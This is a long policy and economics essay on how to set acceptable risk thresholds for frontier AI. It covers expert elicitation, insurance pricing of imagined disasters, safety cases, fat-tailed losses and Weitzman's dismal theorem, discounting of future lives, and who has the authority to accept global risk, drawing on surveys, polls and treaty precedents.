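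Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four factors is typically wrong by a factor of two, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of four when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 16 when they are all in the same direction.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies, and nine accepted. Each made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more when the estimates concerned models stronger than any that existed. For one factor, an expert gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, possibly because the expert had overlooked that level.

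Nine experts could not produce the thousands of estimates needed for all the scenarios, so the researchers used a language model in five expert roles for the rest. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower, and the increase in total risk predicted by the human experts could be more than ten times the model's. The AI available in late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the starting figures had, which removed some of the rare, very large losses from the average.

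The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their results can still show which questions matter most, much as the reactor study identified small leaks. The method would be harder to apply to an AI takeover because there is no past record for the third stage.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

A risk model leaves out disasters that nobody has thought of, in effect giving them a probability of zero. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios, so that fewer catastrophes remain unimagined, while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost. Officials would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat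 the exercise.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the American government should have insurers estimate their losses from the most severe AI risks, as it has done for terrorism. The government has asked insurers to price an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and it specifies the street corner, the amount of material and the wind direction. Insurers report their likely losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

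In the simplest model, the expected yearly loss is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's yearly frequency times its average damage. Suppose a country has two AI accidents a year that cost $50 million each, for a total of $100 million. The writers then describe a fault that shuts down hospitals nationwide, and the underwriters judge that it would happen once in 500 years and cost $200 billion. That scenario adds $400 million a year, which raises the expected loss to $500 million, five times the estimate from the accident record alone.

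Detail can also mislead, because a vivid story may seem more likely than a vague one. A story with five steps, each 50 percent likely once the previous one has happened, has only a 3 percent chance of coming true. Carpenter and colleagues therefore keep the underwriters independent of the writers. They also expect the process to calm some fears, because underwriters would have to judge how plausible each story is.

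Insurers have a reason to avoid low estimates, since they lose money if they charge too little. This incentive works well for moderate losses, but an insurer with a policy limit of $1 billion would pay only 1 percent of the damage from a $100 billion catastrophe, and nothing after human extinction. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that the most extreme AI risks will need special arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by AI developers and a government guarantee. They also warn that models based on past claims will lag behind changes in AI, and that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three providers, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

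### Safety cases

Safety cases, the structured arguments that Google DeepMind and Waymo use, are an alternative to forecasts and risk models. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation introduced formal safety cases in 1965. For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it publicly will not lead to a catastrophic cyberattack. A developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary skills, or that monitoring would stop anyone who tried to use it for such an attack, and would then support each argument with test results.

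The format of a safety case makes gaps easier to find. If the argument about a model's skills depends on tests run with little computing power, a reviewer can ask what happens when a user applies a hundred times as much. A safety case also applies only to the setting it describes, so permission to offer the model as a monitored service would not cover releasing its weights.

Feakins and colleagues find that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. Aviation engineers build the argument that an aircraft is safe from the first design decisions until it leaves service, and crash-free test flights are only part of their evidence. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for release, when the developer can't easily change how it trained the model. Feakins and colleagues also criticise one published example for attaching evidence to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports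 it. A safety case written this way can become paperwork that confirms a decision the company has already made.

Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases do not estimate the likelihood or severity of harm, so they cannot replace risk modelling. A regulator with a numerical limit would still need an estimate of the risk, and the formula of Ord and his co-authors gives a rough one. Suppose 1 in 50 safety cases of a given quality has a serious flaw, and a model whose safety case has such a flaw has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is then at least 1 in 1,000, however convincing the safety case looks. A safety case of that quality could not show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

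### Why a low estimate needs more support than a high one

The record of past estimates supports Koessler and colleagues' view that such figures should inform decisions but not determine them. Still, a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, so it might as well state how much. In their example, a company could be accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that somebody obtains a biological weapon, whether or not it has written the figure down.

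The shuttle case supports publishing estimates. Because the managers had given a figure, Feynman could compare it with the record of 2,900 rocket flights and show that it was absurd, which nobody could have done with the words "very safe". The reactor study shows the danger of publishing estimates, because its summary presented uncertain numbers so confidently that readers could easily mistake them for facts. The remedy was to give the error range and the assumptions more prominence, not to replace the numbers with words.

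The incentive to report low numbers is a more serious problem. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the reactor study to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. An AI company with a product to sell has an even stronger motive. Low estimates also deserve suspicion because nuclear calculations mostly erred on the low side, and because a very small estimate should be raised to allow for possible mistakes in the argument behind it.

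A regulator should therefore treat high and low estimates differently. If a company's own analysis puts the risk at 2 percent and the limit is 1 percent, the regulator can stop the release without much further work, because the company had an incentive to find a lower figure. If the analysis puts the risk at 0.1 percent, the regulator should ask outside assessors for their own estimates and require a margin for error. The reactor record suggests that even a tenfold margin could be too small for the largest accidents. Assessors can also be biased towards high estimates, because an assessor who never approves anything will never be blamed for a disaster. The regulator should ask such an assessor to show which step in the company's analysis is wrong.

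Outsiders can also test a company's method on smaller harms, as Ord and his co-authors suggest for risk estimates in general. If a company's model of cybercrime predicts 50 minor incidents in three months and 500 happen, its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe deserves little trust. An accurate prediction would be weaker evidence that the estimate is right. After Chernobyl, the rate of nuclear incidents fell by about 70 percent, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the share that became very large. A company could likewise predict minor incidents accurately and still badly underestimate the worst case.

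## Whether expected-value arithmetic holds when the worst case is extinction

People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about how to use it. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability by the loss. This makes sense for ordinary accidents, because a regulator decides many similar cases and the gains and losses average out. Extinction can happen only once, so no later success could make up for it. Defenders of the method reply that it does not depend on averaging, because economists derive it from rules for consistent choice that also apply to single decisions. But Millner (2013) points out in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* that those rules do not determine how much value to give each outcome, so someone still has to decide how bad extinction would be.

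### Fat tails

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI accident that kills more than x people is 0.01 × (1,000/x). An accident with more than 1,000 deaths then has a 1 percent chance each year, and one with more than 10,000 has a 0.1 percent chance. The probability density is 10/x², so the expected deaths from accidents that kill between a and 10a people are

∫ x × (10/x²) dx = 10 × ln 10 ≈ 23.

Every tenfold range of death tolls adds the same 23 expected deaths a year, whether it runs from 1,000 to 10,000 or from 800 million to 8 billion, so rare disasters count as much as common ones. The contributions would no longer be equal if the ratio 1,000/x were raised to a different power.

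| Power | Yearly chance of more than 10,000 deaths | Expected deaths a year, accidents killing 1,000 to 10,000 | Expected deaths a year, accidents killing 1,000 to 8 billion | Share from the top tenfold range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 20 | About a millionth |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 23 | 159 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 316 | 22 | 28,000 | 68% |

In all three cases, an accident with more than 1,000 deaths happens about once a century. A hundred years of records would therefore contain about one such accident, far too few to tell the cases apart, even though their expected death totals differ by a factor of 1,400. With a power of 0.5, the formula also leaves a 1-in-280,000 yearly chance of more than 8 billion deaths. This can only mean everyone dies, so it adds another 28,000 expected deaths a year.

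Economists call a tail fat if probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get worse. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two forecasts of global warming that both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The thin-tailed forecast gives a 0.0045 percent chance of at least 20°C, while the fat-tailed one gives 1.7 percent, nearly 400 times as high.

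### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that limited data always leave a fat tail, and that this can make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up today to provide one more guaranteed unit of consumption in a future that a catastrophe might impoverish. His argument, which he called the dismal theorem, has four steps:

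1. With a curvature of 2, an extra unit of consumption becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves.
2. If forecasters knew how widely outcomes vary, the chance of an extreme fall in consumption could shrink fast enough to keep the expected value finite. This happens with a bell curve, for example.
3. Forecasters actually have to estimate the spread from limited data, so they must average over many possible spreads, including very wide ones. The average of many thin-tailed curves can have a fat tail.
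4. In that fat tail, probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises. The expected value therefore grows without limit as the analyst includes worse outcomes.

Suppose the probability falls with the tenth power of the size of the loss, measured in halvings of consumption. A loss of 20 halvings is then about 1,000 times less likely than a loss of 10 (2^10), but it makes an extra unit of consumption about a million times more valuable (4^10). More data might raise the power to 100, but that would only move the problem to larger losses. Probability would then fall faster than value rises between 10 and 20 halvings, but value would again rise faster between 100 and 200 halvings (4^100 against 2^100).

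Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the danger slightly. Pindyck doubts that anyone would read it that way. A more useful reading is that studies that leave out the extreme tail may greatly underestimate the benefit of precautions.

### Replies to Weitzman

If the consumption of someone who now spends $47,000 a year were halved 20 times, they would have less than five cents a year. They would be dead, so further halvings could not make things worse. Pindyck therefore puts a limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption, based on the value of a life or some multiple of it. With any such limit, the expected value is finite even if the tail is fat.

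If the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising beyond some level of warming, a fat-tailed forecast may be less worrying than a thin-tailed one. In Pindyck's climate model, if that value stops rising at 5°C, its expected level is 10.4 times today's under the thin-tailed forecast and 7.9 times under the fat-tailed one. If it stops rising at 20°C, the figures are 13.0 and 20.8.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, considers an asteroid that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under the usual utility functions, which set no limit on how bad an outcome can be, paying would be worthwhile even if the chance of a collision were 10^-1,000,000. Societies do not behave like this, and it is hard to see why they should.

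Weitzman expected this reply and put a limit in his own model. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth 100 times a person's yearly consumption, an extra unit of consumption can be worth at most about 10,000 times its current value. If avoiding it is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption, the maximum is about a million. A tenfold change in a number nobody knows well therefore changes the limit a hundredfold. Weitzman concluded that the problem remains even without the infinity, because the answer still depends on where the analyst sets the limit.

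Other critics noted that the theorem concerns only the first unit that people set aside. Someone who might have no food next year would value the first saved loaf enormously but the hundredth much less, so they would not starve now to save everything. Millner accepts the mathematics but objects that it assumes people can make a guaranteed transfer to the future, when real precautions only change the odds. Even so, in one of Millner's climate examples, the expected loss is infinite whenever curvature is above 1.5.

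Nordhaus also checked whether real disasters have tails as fat as the theorem requires. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that the chance of a fall in output was inversely proportional to its severity raised to a power of about 4.2. For falls of more than 70 percent, the power was about 2.4. In his version of the theorem, the expected value is infinite only if curvature exceeds that power by more than 1, so curvature would have to be above 5.2 on the first estimate or 3.4 on the second. He considers this unlikely, but 3.4 is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck takes from the economic literature. The countries could also trade with and receive aid from the outside world, which would be impossible in a global catastrophe. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2022) tested the theorem for climate change using three economic models. Two did not support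 it, while the third did at low discount rates.

Millner finds the objection to the utility function the most convincing. If utility has a limit, then unless two policies are tied, outcomes below some probability cannot affect which is better. That probability depends on the limit. If extinction is a billion times as bad as the benefit at stake is good, a regulator can disregard only extinction risks well below one in a billion.

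The theorem's claim about learning largely holds despite these replies, although Millner shows that it depends on what forecasters assume before they see data. Limited data often leave the extreme tail uncertain, and the result can depend heavily on the value placed on the worst case. Weitzman makes an exception where analysts have strong grounds to think total damage is limited, which is another reason to treat local AI failures differently from global ones.

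### Several catastrophes at once

Governments also face pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, and *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that governments cannot judge each one separately. In the paper's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. The example assumes that the curvature of utility is 2 and that there is no discounting.

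If there were only one catastrophe, people would give up as much as 33 percent of their consumption, now and in the future, to prevent it. If a second were also coming, they would give up 40 percent to prevent the first, because they would expect to be poorer and each remaining unit of consumption would be worth more to them. To prevent both, they would give up 60 percent, which is less than double the 40 percent they would give up to prevent just the first.

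Suppose that preventing either catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since people would give up 40 percent to prevent one catastrophe. But after paying for the first project, they are poorer and would give up only 33 percent of what remains to prevent the second. The best choice is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other, even though the two are identical.

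Many small dangers create the same problem. If preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should prevent only about 17 of them, however many there are. With a curvature of 4, it should prevent only six. Choosing the most valuable project first can also be a mistake. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the best plan is to prevent the second and third catastrophes but not the first, even though the first would be the right choice if society could prevent only one.

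In Jones's main case, described earlier, society would spend 15.8 percent of GDP on reducing AI risk. If a government used the same method separately for five similar dangers, it would spend 79 percent of GDP. The limit on one risk should therefore depend on what society is already spending to reduce the others.

However, Martin and Pindyck model lost consumption, and extinction can have the opposite effect. If there is a 20 percent chance that a nuclear war will soon kill everyone anyway, preventing AI from causing extinction saves 20 percent fewer expected years of life. Jones notes that his model could account for other extinction risks with a higher discount rate, and that small risks would make little difference.

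### Future generations and the discount rate

The loss from extinction is finite if only people alive today are counted. At the US value of $10 million a life, 8 billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would count as an expected loss of $80 billion. A regulator can compare that with a model's benefits. Counting future generations increases the loss by an amount that depends on how many people would live and whether later lives count for less.

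Suppose a model would save a million people now alive but might cause extinction. Suppose also that, without a catastrophe, 100 million people would be born every year for a million years. Under expected-value arithmetic, the highest acceptable risk is one million divided by the number of lives at stake.

| Whose lives count | Yearly discount rate | Lives at stake | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
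| People alive today | None | 8 billion | 1 in 8,000 |
| Present and future people | 3% | 11 billion | 1 in 11,000 |
| Present and future people | 1% | 18 billion | 1 in 18,000 |
| Present and future people | 0.1% | 108 billion | 1 in 108,000 |
| Present and future people | None | 100 trillion | 1 in 100 million |

Including future people makes the limit a little over twice as strict with a discount rate of 1 percent, and 12,500 times as strict without discounting. The discount rate therefore matters more than the decision to include future people.

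A standard formula for the discount rate on money adds two terms. The first is pure time preference, which gives later well-being less weight just because it comes later. The second is economic growth multiplied by curvature, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With time preference of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and curvature of 2, the rate is 5 percent. But higher incomes are a reason to discount future people's dollars, not their lives, so a regulator who applied the 5 percent rate to deaths would give future deaths too little weight.

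Pure time preference is hard to defend when applied to lives. At 3 percent a year, the rate Growiec and Prettner use, one death today counts as much as 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. A better reason to discount is that humanity may go extinct from other causes. If other dangers carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, and the limit in the example would be about 1 in 108,000. A regulator could at least look for evidence about the yearly chance of extinction.

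People also disagree about whether it is a loss if future people never exist. Bostrom starts from the person-affecting view, under which it is not. Millner describes three other views. The total view adds up everyone's well-being, so it can rank an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, happier one. The average view avoids this, but it implies that a disaster that killed half of humanity would not be bad if the survivors were as well off as before. Millner favours the third view, which counts a new life only to the extent that its well-being exceeds a fixed critical level. If a typical future life is worth 10 and the critical level is 8, each life adds only 2, and the limit in the table's last row loosens to about 1 in 20 million.

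The table leaves out benefits to future people, which can make the limit much looser. Suppose advanced AI would make every life 10 percent better for as long as humanity lasts. The size of the future then scales the benefit and the harm equally and cancels out, so a society that had to choose between AI now and never could accept an extinction risk of up to 9 percent (1 − 1/1.1). If society can wait, and humanity would otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay would give up only ten years of the improvement. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about one in a million. People who care most about future generations therefore have a strong reason to delay AI, but not to reject it forever.

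### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

If all future lives count equally, a safeguard that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save an expected 100,000 lives in the example above. A government should then choose it over a vaccination programme certain to save 50,000 people. Many people find this absurd, because the safeguard would almost certainly make no difference. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this problem, in which a large enough stake can make up for any probability, however small.

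Expected-value arithmetic also makes decisions easy to manipulate. Nobody can tell from evidence whether a probability is one in a billion or one in a trillion, so whoever describes the largest stake wins the argument. A developer could use the same reasoning to justify a dangerous release by claiming a tiny chance that its model would create trillions of happy lives.

One remedy is to limit utility, as Pindyck and Millner suggest. Another is to ignore probabilities below a cut-off, and Nordhaus describes a way to test whether the cut-off matters. A planner deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings first considers only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance per year, then repeats the analysis at 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the safe distance stays near 100 metres, the rarest earthquakes do not affect the decision. If it keeps growing, the calculation has no stable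 answer. An AI regulator could run the same test and report whether its decision changes as the cut-off is lowered.

Ignoring small probabilities has drawbacks too. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 800 expected deaths, and a regulator would not ignore a product that was certain to kill 800 people. If the regulator ignored any risk below one in a million per release, small risks could also add up, as they can under a marginal-risk test. A thousand releases at 0.9 in a million each would carry a total risk of about 0.09 percent, or 7.2 million expected deaths. The regulator should therefore apply the cut-off to the combined risk of all releases over a long period.

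The objection is weak against concern about frontier AI as a whole, because most published estimates of the risk are not tiny. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to about 30 million expected deaths at today's population, not counting future generations. The objection is stronger when a regulator assesses a single release or safeguard that changes the risk by one in a billion.

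## Who may accept a risk on behalf of everyone

Even a well-calculated threshold lacks authority unless whoever sets it has the right to accept the remaining risk for everyone else. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project faced this problem in 1942 when they considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. According to a 1959 account by the writer Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Calculations showed that ignition was practically impossible, and the first test in 1945 did not ignite the atmosphere. But hardly anyone outside the project knew about the question, so the public had no say in the limit.

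### Regulators, developers or the exposed public

The case for regulators starts from a conflict of interest. Suppose an accident on an oil platform would cost its operator $1 billion and everyone else another $4 billion. A $15 million safety valve would cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. That cut is worth $50 million to society as a whole but only $10 million to the operator, so the operator would leave the valve out. An operator that sets its own safety limit has a reason to choose one that doesn't require the valve.

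Norway's petroleum regulations require operators to write their own criteria for acceptable risk from major accidents, on the principle that operators are fully responsible for finding and controlling hazards. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) examines this practice using expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice. It concludes that authorities should write any such criteria, as they do in Britain, because the industry's own would not generally serve society as a whole. Companies that sign the European code of practice for AI also write their own acceptance criteria.

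Governments have a conflict of interest too. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so an American regulator who counted only American lives would ignore 96 percent of the deaths in an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

The case for letting developers decide is that they know the most. A developer sees its own test results first, understands how it trained the model and can change a safeguard within hours. But knowing the size of a risk does not settle whether other people should bear it. Khlaaf and West note that Chauncey Starr, the engineer who tried to derive risk limits from accident statistics, thought a technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's quota, the regulator sets a cap and the company decides freely below it, so the company can use its knowledge without choosing the limit.

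The argument for letting the public decide is that nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe in the way that people who fear flying can take the train. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* includes the principle that other people's activities should not significantly increase the natural risks of our daily lives without our personal consent. Taken literally, this would let any one of eight billion people veto a model that posed a significant risk, and children and future generations could not consent. Public consent to AI therefore has to be collective, and somebody still has to decide which risks are significant enough to need it.

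### When a small chance of death is fair

A majority vote does not show that a risk is fair to the minority. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from a presumption that nobody may expose another person to risk. Applied strictly, this would forbid driving. Hansson therefore makes an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone gains from roads and cars.

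Hansson's test is stricter than cost-benefit analysis. Suppose an AI system gives everyone a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, that risk is equivalent to a loss of $100 per person. Nine people in ten gain $1,000 from the system, and the rest gain nothing. A cost-benefit test approves the system because total gains are nine times total losses, but Hansson's test rejects it because one person in ten is left worse off. The winners could remove that objection by paying about $11 each, enough to give every loser $100.

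A company that pays people to accept a risk of death would have to pay them in advance, since nobody can compensate the dead. But a very poor person may accept $5 for a risthat a rich person would refuse for $500, so the company could buy consent most cheaply from the people with the least money.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a different test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An act is permissible only if people could justify it by principles that others could not reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so small gains to many people cannot together outweigh a grave harm to one. In Scanlon's example, a worker at a television station is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks. To free the worker at once, rescuers must interrupt the broadcast of a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks they must do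 so, however many viewers there are.

Philosophers disagree about how to extend this test to risk. If the objection of whoever eventually dies counts in full, flying aircraft over houses is impermissible, because one will crash into a house sooner or later. If each person's objection is instead weighted by their chance of being harmed, people have only a weak objection to a tiny risk. Scanlon at first resisted weighting objections by probability but later moved towards it.

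Weighing each person's objection by the probability of harm does not give AI's critics an automatic veto. A healthy person can object to a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, but a patient with a 50 percent chance of dying from a disease that only AI could cure has a stronger objection to a ban. If AI offered only better entertainment, the healthy person's objection would prevail, even against billions of users. The number of people who benefit is therefore not enough to justify the risk. The justification depends on how badly any one of them needs the benefit, and on whether it could still be provided after a delay or by a safer design.

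Scanlon's test also fails to distinguish a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies from the certain deaths of 8,000 people chosen at random, because it considers people one at a time. Limits on individual risk have the same flaw.

### A survey of 166 experts

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. The researchers, from the OECD, the University of Oxford and GovAI, also ran a public consultation that summer with 45 participants. The table gives the experts' average agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

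| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last row has the lowest score in the survey. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored highest, at 1.56, followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them, at 1.54.

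The support for panels should be read with some caution, because about 70 percent of the invitations went to a network of experts who advise the OECD and are likely candidates for a panel themselves. Respondents wanted input from researchers (1.43) more than from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) or the general public (0.66). Some warned that the public often lacks technical knowledge. This is a good reason to have specialists estimate risks, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether a risk is worth taking.

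Respondents supported capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01), which are abilities that no safeguard would make acceptable. They were lukewarm about compute thresholds (0.28). They wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions about release (1.22), but their average score was zero on whether exceeding one should automatically block a model, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis received almost equal support as ways to justify a risk threshold (0.59 to 0.63), so the survey is little help in choosing among them.

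The experts disagreed most about whether to use compute thresholds at all, and about whether capability thresholds should decide when development pauses. Private-sector respondents leaned against using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else supported it (0.79). They also opposed separate thresholds for open models (−0.42 versus 0.52) and were less keen for companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 versus 1.33). In all three cases, the private-sector answer would mean less oversight of companies, which supports Abrahamsen and Aven's conclusion, though companies may also know better than outsiders how poor a measure compute is.

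### How much AI risk the public accepts

Most polls ask whether people worry about AI, not how much risk they would accept in return for its benefits. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes an Australian survey that came closer, asking 933 people to weigh a risk against a delay or a benefit. American polls from September 2026 include AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For a third, conducted by the firm Public First for Politico, this report relies on an account by the Chinese-language service of Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet.

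| Survey | Choice put to respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noetel | Whether to delay advanced AI by ten years to cut catastrophic risk from 5 to 0.5 percent | 80% in favour |
| Noetel | Whether to accept a catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would refuse even a 1% risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether to make companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% in favour, 9% against |
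| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Public First, from Sputnik | Whether the US should fall behind other countries for safer AI, or accept risk to keep its lead | 43% would fall behind, 37% would accept the risk |

The second row conflicts with Bostrom's simple formula, which implies that someone with 40 years left to live should accept up to a 33 percent risk of death to gain another 20 years. Half of the Australians refused a 1 percent risk. They may have doubted the promised benefits, or objected to gambling with other people's lives as well as their own. Either way, a regulator who used the formula would impose a risk that many people reject.

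The polls are much weaker evidence for any particular number. Noetel also found that 94 percent of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but they could agree to that without giving anything up. The Quinnipiac University Poll mentioned slower development but not, for example, patients who would wait longer for a cure. Opinion can also shift along party lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals with that concern has risen from 42 to 61 percent since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. A threshold based on polls would change with opinion even if the danger stayed the same.

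### Accepting a risk because a rival will

Competition can lead companies and governments to accept a risk that they might otherwise reject. Suppose two countries each run an AI programme with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. Each would stop if it were sure the other would too. Neither is sure, so both continue, and everyone on Earth faces a risk of nearly 10 percent. Each government has accepted about half of that risk on behalf of people who cannot vote that government out.

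Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans considered competing with China a very important aim for AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

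Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers use the supposed race with China to justify replacing established safety limits with weaker ones, without any democratic debate about how much harm is acceptable. They point out that American engineers developed risk limits for nuclear power during the Cold War, when the United States was in a real arms race. They also think lower standards could defeat their own purpose, because an adversary could exploit unreliable AI inside weapons or power grids.

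Part of their case rests on doubts about whether AI works well enough to give a country an advantage. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to break into major operating systems makes those doubts hard to maintain. But their objection about authority does not depend on them, because the more powerful the technology is, the stranger it is for a company to decide alone how much danger the public should bear.

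Developers can reply that stopping alone may achieve nothing, or may raise the total risk, as in the earlier example of a careful developer who leaves the race to a careless one. A company that honestly believes this has a serious reason to continue.

But this argument depends on a forecast of what rivals will do, and a company that wants to continue benefits from a pessimistic one. Its rivals can then cite its decision to justify continuing themselves. The argument also justifies a particular action, but doesn't give the company a general right to decide. Someone without a licence may be right to drive an injured stranger to hospital, but still has to answer to the police afterwards. A company that relies on the argument should likewise publish its evidence about rivals, let outsiders judge it, and commit to stopping if those rivals verifiably stop.

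### What laws, consultations, assemblies and treaties have delivered

Legislation has the most legal force, because voters can remove the people who pass it and courts can enforce it. But legislators rarely vote on a specific probability of harm. Britain's Parliament required employers to do what was "reasonably practicable" about safety and left regulators to set the figures, while California let AI companies choose their own thresholds. Trust is also low, with 39 percent of Americans in the AP-NORC poll saying they could trust neither major party to handle AI well.

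After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear regulators consulted the public on numerical safety goals. They held workshops, invited comments on a draft and tried the goals out for several years before making them final in 1986. This process produced a published standard that regulators still use, but it did not secure the consent of the communities that bear the risk. In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for the country's most radioactive waste, over the state's objections. The government spent billions of dollars on the site but never opened it. Finland instead gave local councils a veto. The council of Eurajoki voted to accept a waste repository in 2000, and construction went ahead. A veto can therefore help a project succeed, but only if an unwilling community can refuse the risk and a willing one can accept it instead, and neither is possible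 when the risk is global.

Members of citizens' assemblies are chosen at random and spend weeks hearing evidence, which answers the complaint that the public knows too little. The assemblies' influence depends on what politicians do next. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change in 2020. The president had promised to pass them on without a filter, but his government weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly on AI could consider trade-offs like the one in the Australian survey, such as how long a delay to accept in return for cutting a risk from 5 to 0.5 percent. Its answer would have more influence if the government promised in advance to put it to a vote.

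Only an international agreement can cover people in countries that have no frontier AI companies. The closest precedent is the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Their tests had spread radioactive fallout over countries that had no say, and each side had pointed to the other's tests to justify its own. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980, but the treaty still ended atmospheric testing by the two countries that had done most of it. Other countries could detect such tests from far away, which helped. A dangerous training run is harder to see from abroad, so an AI treaty would probably need inspectors inside data centres. The 27 nations that agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds have not committed to anything close to that.
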